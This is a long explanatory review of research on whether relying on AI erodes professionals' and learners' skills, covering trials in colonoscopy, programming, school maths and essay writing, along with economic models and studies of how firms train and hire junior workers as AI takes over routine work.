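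The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, which newer models have far surpassed. The misjudgement may persist even as tools improve, because these were skilled people doing familiar work and they got both the direction and the size of the effect wrong. But they misjudged how long the work took, and someone who is bad at estimating time can still be good at judging their own ability.

METR reported in early 2026 that it had struggled to repeat the experiment with newer tools because many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the new data likely understate its benefit. Developers who returned from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, but the margin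 of error included no effect.

This reluctance is evidence that the developers depended on AI in an everyday sense, but it does not show that they had become worse at programming. People who refuse to give up a dishwasher can still wash plates. METR did not test the developers' unaided ability before and after a period of AI use, so neither trial measured skill loss. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that a randomised trial at Anthropic quizzed programmers without AI, but the quiz tested what they had just learned from a new task, not what they already knew.

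The same article describes a 2018 study of accountants by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. The accountants had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. By the time it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software was not AI, and the study covers one group in one profession, but the loss of skill, which took years of disuse, is clearer than in the colonoscopy results.

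### Would experts notice the decline?

Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay* (2024) that experts may lose skill without realising it. People normally notice that they are out of practice because their results get worse. An expert who works with AI keeps getting good results because the AI makes up for the lost skill, and may take those results as proof that they are as capable as before. The decline then shows only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The researchers base this argument on earlier research into automation and skill decay, and did not measure experts' decline themselves.

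METR's first trial fits the argument loosely, since the developers misjudged how AI was affecting their work. Colonoscopy seems a harder case for it, because doctors can look up their own detection rates. Budzyń and Romańczyk advise them to track those rates with and without AI to catch any change early. But over 100 examinations, a doctor whose true rate is 28% will usually record between 19% and 37% by chance. That variation would hide a real fall of six points for a long time, and for even longer if the doctor examined only some patients without AI. An expert could therefore miss a decline without being overconfident.

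For the same reason, surveys of professionals are poor evidence about skill. In a June 2026 survey of US health workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Hospital executives share the concern. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, who asked whether AI that diagnoses difficult cases would lead to "some kind of deskilling". Both sources report worry rather than measured skill loss, and if Macnamara and colleagues are right, professionals who aren't worried are no better informed about their own skills.

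One of the executives in Tanner's article doubts that every lost skill matters. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. His example shows that technology can make an old skill less necessary, but it is no guide to how long that takes or what happens to patients in the meantime.

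### What would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. Comparing each doctor with themselves removes the effect of differences between doctors, but a doctor who loses skill during the AI period may carry the loss into the next one, which would make the two periods look alike.

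Researchers could avoid that by comparing separate groups. They would first measure how well every doctor detects polyps without AI, then randomly give AI to half of them for a year or more, and then test both groups without it. Part of the test should use recorded examinations in which the researchers know where the polyps are, so that all the doctors face the same patients. In live examinations, they would need to record withdrawal times. The AI group should then work without the software for several weeks and take the test again. If they had fallen behind the other group but quickly caught up, the likely cause of the gap would be a lapse in attention. If they stayed behind, it would look much more like lost skill.

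By a standard calculation, such a trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would need more than that after accounting for the tendency of each doctor's results to be similar. The Polish study had 795 examinations in one group and 648 in the other.

The US veterans' hospitals already have part of what is needed to test this. According to Calafiore, a study there compared 269 doctors at 42 randomly selected sites that had the software with 547 doctors at 97 control sites. If the 42 sites switched the software off on some days, researchers could compare the two groups' unaided detection. They would have to do this while the control sites still lack the software and while doctors are still willing to work without it, which METR's experience with programmers suggests may not last.

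## Do people who learn with AI still learn the skill?

Researchers have run more than a dozen trials in which they gave learners AI at random and later tested them without it. The results range from clear harm to clear benefit. There are still no such trials on doctors, which are harder to run.

### Maths practice with and without the answers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one of the largest studies, with about 1,000 pupils in Turkish high-school maths classes (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Some pupils practised without AI. Others had a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, which would solve any problem they typed in. A third group had a tutor, built on the same model, that gave hints teachers had designed but withheld the solutions.

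According to Fan's summary, pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils with no AI, but 17% lower in the later exam, which everyone took without AI. Pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice than those with no AI and did not score detectably lower in the exam.

The tutor avoided the harm, but it did not clearly teach pupils more than ordinary practice did. Pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores, but did about as well in the exam as pupils who had never had AI.

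University students learning to write mathematical proofs had a similar experience, but without the harm. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in which 75 students got early access to an AI chatbot and automated homework feedback, while 78 had to wait.

Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points out of about 100. On the midterm, which students took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a gap that could easily be chance. Sixteen of the 75 never used the AI, which would have diluted any effect.

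### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Adults who use AI while learning something new for work can also learn less. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the trial at Anthropic that quizzed programmers on a task they had just done. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, used Python every week but did not know Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that run several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other coded by hand. Everyone knew a quiz would follow.

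Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. It describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, though the difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors, and the researchers suspect that fixing them taught these programmers to debug. Programmers need this skill to check code that an AI has written. But the quiz came only minutes after the task, so the trial does not show whether the gap would have lasted.

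### Less ability or less effort?

Some of the harm may come from people trying less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 US adults. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, alone or with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers. The second trial repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

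| Trial | Solved without AI, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, corrected design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the harm. To remove people who could not do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could solve three by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore kept many of its weakest participants, who would have been removed from the other group.

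In the second trial, everyone first took a short test without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The 6-point gap is the more trustworthy estimate for fractions. The reading trial found a larger gap, but it kept only 168 people.

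The adults had missed some practice and may also have become less willing to struggle, but fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made them forget how to add fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slower and harder. They tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect might wear off within the hour. It would matter more if it returned every time a student switched from the chatbot to a textbook.

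### Learners who gained from AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Only some could use ChatGPT. All of them then took a test without help, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, also without help.

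On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and those allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher. That is 0.28 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. Graders also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 SD higher. Both later results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 and p = 0.083).

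Cheating may account for part of the immediate gain. More students in the AI group admitted using forbidden help on the first test, and leaving them out reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported cheating in the second session and the supervisors saw none, so cheating is less likely to explain the smaller gain a week later.

These students may have gained where Bastani's pupils lost because they were learning different things. The Middlebury tests asked mainly about facts and concepts, which a student can pick up by reading a good explanation, and students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Maths and programming exams test the same work that the AI does for students during practice. This can't fully explain the difference, because *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research by Melumad and Yun in which people who learned from AI summaries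 ended up with shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

The time students spend working also matters. Both Middlebury groups worked for about 33 minutes, because the laboratory offered little else to do. At home, a student who finishes an essay early can stop. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn that their result does not mean widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

They also pooled 14 other trials and found an average gain of 0.19 SD in unaided scores (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Harm is therefore not the typical result in experiments. But many of these trials tested specially designed tutors rather than the chatbots most students use. Many studies in this field are also small. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of AI and learning in which only 21% met a minimum standard for number of participants.

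Some workers have kept their gains as well. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI that suggested replies during chats. The AI helped novices and less skilled agents most. Yao reports that when it broke down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. An outage is a good test because agents cannot prepare for it. Speed is only one part of the skill, but the agents had apparently learned something from the suggestions. Each suggestion gave them an example of a good reply to a real customer, and they still had to decide whether to send it, edit it or write their own.

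### How long do the effects last?

Most of these tests came within minutes or days. André Barcaui (2025) waited 45 days before giving 120 undergraduates a surprise test. Fan reports that those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. This is one small trial, but it is a reason not to assume that the Middlebury gain would have lasted another month.

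Two much-discussed studies add little evidence on this question. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues ran the 54-person essay-writing experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, using EEG to record electrical activity in the brain. The study was small and mostly measured people while they had the AI, and lower brain activity during assisted work does not show what someone can do later. Michael Gerlich's survey linked heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

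### Two years of homework in China

Researchers have to use records of ordinary study to see what happens over years. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. During that time, the share who said they used AI rose from almost zero to about 80%, according to The Decoder.

Pupils started using AI at different times, so the researchers estimated its effect by comparing how a pupil's scores changed after starting with how other pupils' scores changed over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between pupils and anything that affects everyone at once, such as a hard exam.

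After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on it fell by 30%. Within six months, their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell by 18% for high school and 24% for college. The full loss took about two years to appear, and no trial described here ran long enough to detect it.

But pupils chose when to start using AI, and the method cannot account for changes in their lives that led to that choice. A pupil may turn to AI because they are losing interest in school, and would have done worse in exams anyway. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, though Bastani and colleagues also found a loss in a randomised experiment.

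### Word problems, graph problems and supervised tests

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), the study Fan cites, compares types of problem to avoid the question of who chooses to use AI. It covers 3.2 million maths exercises from ALEKS, an online learning platform. Some are word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot. Others require the student to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

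The researchers estimated this with a model in which

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × W × T.

W is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and T counts the quarters since ChatGPT's release. The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affect both types of problem. β therefore measures the change in time specific to word problems. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time each quarter, which adds up to 27% over 11 quarters. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. The researchers detected no fall among fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use AI on their own.

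To check whether students had simply become better at word problems, the researchers analysed 12.2 million answers from a placement test that more than 400 US colleges use. The time students spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems when nobody supervised the test, but did not change when someone did. This is strong evidence that students were using AI when they could.

The evidence that students learned less is much weaker. It comes from 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions that the platform had assigned at random. The odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. If students had previously got 60% of word problems right, a fall of that size would take them to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

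Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can easily explain why scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. But students who look up answers during an unsupervised test will score higher whether or not AI has harmed their learning. The fall in supervised scores needs its own explanation, and AI may not be the only one. For example, disrupted schooling during the pandemic could have hurt performance on word problems more than on graphs. The study-time records also cover different students from those who took the placement test. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there.

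### Competitive programmers

Yao studied competitive programmers, who have a strong reason to build skill. They solve set problems against the clock, and many practise unsupervised on a website called Codeforces. The best also enter contests such as the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams compete in person without AI. The qualifying rounds also ban AI. Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and linked some of them to the entry lists of these contests.

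The website does not record AI use, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Programmers who write their own code often fail and quickly try again, while those who paste in an AI's solution are more likely to succeed first time. Yao therefore combined three signs of AI use into one score: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer retries within half an hour of a failure.

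Among users who had not entered the supervised contests, those whose style was one standard deviation more AI-like gained about 18 fewer rating points on average, compared with an overall average gain of 300. Among contest entrants, there was no clear relationship. Among ICPC contestants who had started competing since AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had become more AI-like tended to be on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds had already removed people who let AI do their practice, leaving those who used it to practise better.

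The evidence linking this study's results to AI is weak. The change in practice style did not begin when either GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, or ChatGPT came out. It was also largest on fairly hard problems, which AI handled worse than easy ones. A careful programmer who tests code at home before submitting it would produce the same pattern in the data. Yao also found that ordinary users whose own style moved furthest towards the AI-like pattern improved no less than others. The study gives some support to the idea that the same tool can help some learners and hold others back, but it does not show that AI caused either result.

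### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

Most of these results fit the explanation that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and use AI to explain or check things, but not when AI does the thinking for them. The pupils in Turkey learned less with a chatbot that gave answers, but not with one that gave hints. In China, Strömberg and colleagues found the losses concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little.

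The Middlebury students also fit the pattern. Those who had ChatGPT write for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 SD above those of students without AI. A week later, when they worked alone, they no longer had an advantage. Students who had mainly asked ChatGPT to explain things still scored higher on the test. But only seven students had used ChatGPT purely to do the work.

Shen and Tamkin's trial was also small. Twelve programmers relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and they averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it for explanations and averaged 65% or more. The highest scorers were two people who let the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked. They averaged 86%, while four who let it write everything without asking such questions averaged 39%. If that difference is real, learning depends on whether people work to understand the code,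 which they can do without writing it.

In all these comparisons, learners chose how to use the AI. This is a weakness because more motivated or capable people may choose better habits, and they would have learned more anyway. Fan points out that researchers have randomised the interface but not how learners use it.

Liu and colleagues' second trial suggests how much this could matter. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who said they had not used the AI at all. The group that never had AI solved 77%. The people who said they had not used the AI had worked in much the same way as that group, so AI can hardly explain why they did 12 percentage points better. These non-users were probably better at fractions or more determined, although the groups' scores on the short opening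 test had not differed significantly.

Random assignment establishes that access to AI lowered the average by 6 points, but not how that loss was distributed. The results are consistent with an average loss of 6 points in every group. They are also consistent with no harm to people who asked for hints or ignored the AI, and an average loss of about 10 points among people who asked it for answers.

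A stronger test is to choose at random which learners are pushed towards better habits. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this while keeping the underlying AI tool the same, for example by withholding answers or requiring learners to take notes. In four of them, the push raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In Bastani's trial, one of the four, learners who used the tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those who used the open chatbot. These experiments are the best evidence for the explanation because keener learners were equally likely to be in either group.

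Even so, pushing learners to do the thinking themselves can change other things too. Teachers had designed the tutor's hints, and good hints might help pupils who put in no extra effort. In one of the two experiments that found no benefit, written guidance led learners to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. They may have replaced pasting with another passive habit, or pasting may have harmed learning less than it seemed to.

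Learners who hand over their thinking usually finish sooner, so another possible explanation is that they learn less just because they spend less time on the material. That could account for much of the Chinese result. It does not explain why the programmers who used AI scored far lower, since they worked for almost as long as those without it.

How much a person already knows may also matter. David Autor and colleagues gave an AI drafting assistant to junior and senior patent lawyers. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers drafted sections of patents and criticised existing drafts, then repeated both tasks three months later, and raters scored the work without knowing who had used AI. Yao reports that the assistant improved the drafts while lawyers had it. In a later task without AI, seniors who had used the assistant did better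 than seniors who had not, but juniors showed no gain on average.

More of the juniors who had used AI did well, and more did badly, than juniors who had not, a, difference that the average does not show. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others, and that lawyers may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn from AI's drafts. If they are right, telling beginners to do their own thinking will not be enough, because a junior lawyer who cannot yet tell a strong patent claim from a weak one has little basis for questioning the AI's version.

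## How will experts be trained if AI does the junior work?

Junior lawyers have usually learned the basics on the job. They spend their first years reviewing contracts and searching documents for partners, who correct their work and let them watch how a partner handles a client. If AI reviews the contracts, a firm has less reason to hire juniors.

### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker distinguished specific training, such as learning a firm's own filing system, from general training, such as learning to draft a contract, which is useful at any firm. A firm that pays for general training may lose its money when a rival hires the trained worker. By Becker's reasoning, firms will therefore provide too little general training unless workers pay for it in some way.

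Few people can pay cash for training at the start of a career, and borrowing is hard. In an interview with Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, the economist Luis Garicano explained that a lender cannot repossess a skill. Workers who instead sell an investor a share of their future earnings have less reason to work hard. The one exception Garicano could think of was professional football, where a club that trains a player can collect a fee when another club signs them.

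Most juniors do routine work in exchange for their training. In *The AI Becker problem* (Silicon Continent), Garicano describes this arrangement at law firms. A firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers the associate's salary and the cost of teaching them. The associate accepts dull work and lower pay in return for tacit knowledge.

Once AI can review contracts cheaply, an associate's time earns a law firm much less, and the firm loses the income that used to pay for training. Rivals can still poach anyone it does train.

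### When is an apprentice still worth training?

Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo first modelled this bargain without AI, in *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017). In their model, a master has knowledge that an apprentice wants, but the apprentice has no money and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned so far. The master therefore teaches slowly, always holding back enough that the apprentice gains more by staying than by leaving.

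The master first gives the apprentice, for free, enough knowledge to produce 1/e (about 37%) of a fully trained worker's output. The apprentice earns the rest of the knowledge by working.

A simple version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained worker produces Y a year, both sides discount future income at a rate r, and training lasts T years. The apprentice gets nothing until the training ends and then keeps everything they produce. To stop the apprentice leaving early, the master must limit what they can produce at time t to

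y(t) = Y × e^(−r(T − t)).

The apprentice's output thus grows at the rate r, as Garicano and Rayo had already found in a 2013 draft. The master collects all of it, and at the start of the training this is worth

T × Y × e^(−rT).

A longer apprenticeship gives the master more years of work, but the apprentice must start with less knowledge and so produces less at first. The master does best when the apprenticeship lasts T = 1/r, with the apprentice starting at Y/e. Real trainees are paid, but the same logic holds as long as they earn less than they produce.

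Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to the model in two ways. AI takes over the work of anyone below a certain level of knowledge, so an apprentice is useful only above that threshold. It may also make fully trained people more productive. What happens to training depends on the expertise leverage ratio:

R = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

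This is the latest definition. Garicano and Rayo originally divided the graduate's AI-assisted output by what AI produces alone. The two definitions give different results if a novice who has just passed the threshold produces noticeably more with AI than AI does alone.

When R is above e, the master would have started the apprentice above AI's level even without AI. AI therefore takes none of the work the apprentice would have done in exchange for training, and training lasts as long as before. The career is at least as profitable as before AI, and more profitable if AI has raised the graduate's output.

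When R is below e, the usual starting point is too low, because AI can do everything an apprentice at that level can do. The master has to give away more knowledge at the beginning and has less left to sell. Training gets shorter, and the master stops offering it if it no longer covers the master's costs.

The table applies the simple version above to two invented cases, one below e and one above it. The firm and the apprentice both discount future income at 20% a year. The last row shows what the apprentice's work is worth to the firm at the start of training.

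| | Before AI | AI mainly helps experts | AI mainly replaces juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate's yearly output | $100,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Yearly output of a novice who just outperforms AI | n/a | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Expertise leverage ratio | n/a | 4 | 1.2 |
| Apprentice's starting output | $37,000 | $74,000 | $100,000 |
| Length of training | 5 years | 5 years | 11 months |
| Value to the firm | $184,000 | $368,000 | $91,000 |

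Suppose the firm also spends $100,000 to recruit each apprentice and get them started. Hiring was still worthwhile before AI, and it becomes more so where AI mainly helps experts. Where AI mainly replaces juniors, the firm would lose $9,000 on each apprentice, so it hires none. Garicano (2025) also warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that collapse is most likely when these initial costs are high.

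Training can become more profitable even when the ratio is below e. If the graduate produced $200,000 and the novice who just outperforms AI produced $100,000, R would be 2 and training would last about three and a half years. The firm would gain about $347,000, far more than before AI. In the model, the career always survives if the ratio is above e, but below e its survival depends on how much AI has raised the graduate's output.

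In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026), Rayo describes this as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor when it takes over basic work and the ceiling when it lets trained people do more. Nobody has measured the ratio between the two for any profession. Garicano told Epoch AI that he and Rayo hoped others would try, but he agreed that an estimate could soon be out of date because the models improve quickly.

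The model also assumes that newcomers can learn only from the master, but the customer-support agents who kept working faster when their AI broke down had apparently learned from its suggestions. If AI can pass on experts' know-how, newcomers need to do less work for experts in exchange for it. Support chats are short and repetitive, though, and it is less clear that an AI could teach someone to run a merger.

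### Worse training without fewer junior jobs

Garicano and Rayo consider one master and one apprentice. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models a whole economy and finds that automation can damage training even if every junior keeps a job.

People in Ide's model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. Each expert's team must complete a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do some and novices do the rest, which takes more than one novice per team. Since there are only as many novices as experts, the weakest experts cannot profitably hire anyone and stay idle. The better experts each pass their skill on to more than one novice, so average skill rises from one generation to the next.

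Novices accept lower pay to work for a better expert because they will earn more later. But wages cannot fall below zero, since novices have no savings and cannot borrow. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places even when they pay nothing. The real-life equivalent might be very long hours for modest pay. Ide notes that the consulting firm McKinsey accepts about 0.6% of applicants, but acknowledges that such firms also select for ability.

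In Ide's numerical illustration, machines learn to do more of the routine tasks, so each team needs 1.2 novices instead of 1.7. In an economy with 100 experts and 100 novices, the number of experts running teams rises from about 59 to about 83. All 100 novices still have work, but the best 59 experts now train only about 71 of them. The other 29 learn from experts who were previously too unproductive to run a team.

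Ide compares output with and without the new automation:

output with ÷ output without = (m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θt).

Here m is the productivity of machines, h is the productivity of novices, Δ is the amount of newly automated work, n is the number of novices per team before the change, and t is the number of periods since then. θ measures how common exceptionally skilled experts are. Ide's illustration uses m/h = 2, Δ = 0.5, n = 1.7 and θ = 0.5.

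The first term is 1.41, because machines do the newly automated tasks better than novices did. The second is 1.19, because more experts can now run teams. Together they raise output by 68% immediately. The third term starts at 1 and shrinks by 16% each period, because fewer novices learn from the best experts, which makes the next generation of teachers weaker. Output is still 41% higher after one period and 19% higher after two, but the gain is gone after three.

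In the model's illustration, growth falls from about 30% per period to 10%. The discount rate implies that each period lasts about ten years, so the economy would be better off for nearly three decades before it fell behind. These numbers are not a forecast, but a delay that long would make the damage hard to notice while firms were still deciding how much to automate.

Experts adopt the machines because they benefit immediately. A novice who could borrow would pay a top expert to keep a training place open, but the limit on wages prevents this. The expert therefore ignores part of the income that the novice, and the people the novice later teaches, would have earned. Ide shows that this can reduce total welfare if people give enough weight to future income.

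The outcome reverses if automation lets the best experts take on much more work, which it may do by reducing the time they spend supervising each project. With teams of 1.2 novices, a top expert running one and a half times as many projects would train 1.8 people, more than the original 1.7, and growth would rise. Ide calls this a scale effect and thinks it has been too weak so far to outweigh the loss of junior places, perhaps because current AI saves too little time or because experts have limited attention. New kinds of work for juniors would also raise growth, because the best experts would have a reason to hire more of them.

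Who people work beside seems to matter, though the assumption that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly is unrealistic. Ide cites a study by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues of a large US company that closed offices and later ordered staff back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away, which is an example of Becker's problem because the company had trained people for its rivals.

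Losing junior work also has a partial historical precedent. In a dissertation covering 1940 to 2000, Kashkarov found that younger workers could become less likely to reach highly skilled jobs when the routine jobs that had led to them disappeared. Many found another route, but often lost some of the value of their earlier experience. Workers in Ide's model have no other route, so the model may overstate how much losing junior work would hurt them.

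### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The two most cited studies of junior hiring both found a decline. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, compared workers of different ages in occupations more or less exposed to AI. It used records from the largest US payroll provider, running to July 2025 in the version Garicano describes. Ide reports its estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, with no corresponding fall among senior workers. Because the 16% is a relative fall, it also reflects job growth in less exposed occupations and does not mean that one in six young workers lost their jobs.

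Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using US résumés and job advertisements that covered about 62 million workers. According to Ide, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) adds that the adopters mainly slowed their hiring and promoted more of their existing staff. Juniors who already have a job may therefore be advancing faster, while fewer people are hired into junior jobs.

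Neither study assigned AI at random, and other things that affect hiring changed in the same years. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and when borrowing gets more expensive, firms often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Many firms, especially in technology, had also over-hired in 2021 and 2022. Garicano named the economic cycle and this over-hiring as possible causes of the early figures. Unemployment among new US graduates had risen by 30% since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers, but he called this the weakest type of correlation.

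Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by controlling for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as more expensive credit. They also found a decline outside computing jobs, where over-hiring was less of a problem. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and did not appear where AI mainly assists them, a pattern that is hard to explain by interest rates alone. These are good replies, but controlling for firm-wide shocks would not remove differences in how a shock affects jobs within the same firm. A firm short of money may cut its junior programmers first and keep its junior nurses, for reasons unrelated to AI.

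The evidence was still contested in late 2026. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026) cites studies finding declines among young workers in occupations exposed to AI in both the US and Sweden. It also cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that the apparent effect of AI was considerably weaker in some settings once they accounted for remote work. Juniors are harder to train when they work from home, so firms may stop hiring them for jobs that can be done remotely, many of which are also exposed to AI. Studies by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD found either no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived or no rise in unemployment.

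Results from other countries and datasets also vary. Ide cites a British study that found losses similar to the American ones, and a Brazilian study in which AI seemed to displace young people from administrative jobs but help them in production jobs. In Denmark, many workers adopted chatbots, with little measurable effect on their earnings. Johnston and Makridis found gains in employment and pay for younger US workers, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the data behind this result may be too coarse to show the losses. Together, the studies show that exposed US occupations have likely lost some junior jobs, but they do not settle how much of that loss AI caused.

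In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, reported in McKinsey Quarterly, those who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year outnumbered those who expected a decrease by nearly three to one. Yet a third said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from. Expectations are weak evidence about hiring, but hiring statistics would not show this loss of learning, because a junior can have a job and still learn less in it.

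There are no data yet on what displaced juniors go on to learn, and Ide says there is no systematic evidence even on where they end up. Anecdotal reports describe graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, which is the kind of move his model predicts. But a smaller firm may also give a beginner more varied work and more of a partner's time. To find out what these juniors learn, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years, record who they worked with, and test what they could do without AI.

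### What if AI soon does the experts' work too?

Training a specialist takes years, while METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every few months. If someone starts a five-year apprenticeship now, AI could be doing the expert's job too by the time they finish. In that case, not training them would have reduced economic output only a little.

Garicano and Rayo's model assumes that a fully trained person still produces more than AI. As AI catches up with the graduate, R falls towards 1 and the master has nothing left to sell. Training then ends, but it is no longer economically necessary. The costly case comes earlier, when experts still add value but firms can no longer train them profitably. In the table's third case, the graduate produces $20,000 a year more than a novice who barely outperforms AI, yet the firm hires nobody.

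Ide's model assumes that machines do only routine tasks, a human expert has to direct each team, and only people have expertise. If AI could direct the work or hold the expertise itself, growth would no longer depend on which novices learned from which experts. Whether tacit knowledge puts a lasting limit on what machines can do is disputed, and neither model is meant to show that it does.

Garicano takes seriously a scenario in which computing power is almost free and AI that works on its own surpasses nearly everyone, so that people contribute nothing to most tasks. He labels it "Full dystopia (or utopia?)". But if there is still more worthwhile work than computing power to do it, he expects even very capable AI to work alongside people. He said in an interview with Epoch AI that a shortage of experts would be a problem to the extent that AI is not perfect, because somebody has to correct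 its mistakes.

AI may also not fit on a single ladder of knowledge, above the beginner and below the expert, because it sometimes does very hard things well and fails at easy ones. The interviewers raised this with Garicano, who agreed that training would look different if AI did the difficult tasks and anybody could correct its mistakes on the easy ones. Beginners would then be useful from their first day and could again exchange their work for training. But correcting simple mistakes might not teach them much about the difficult part of the job.

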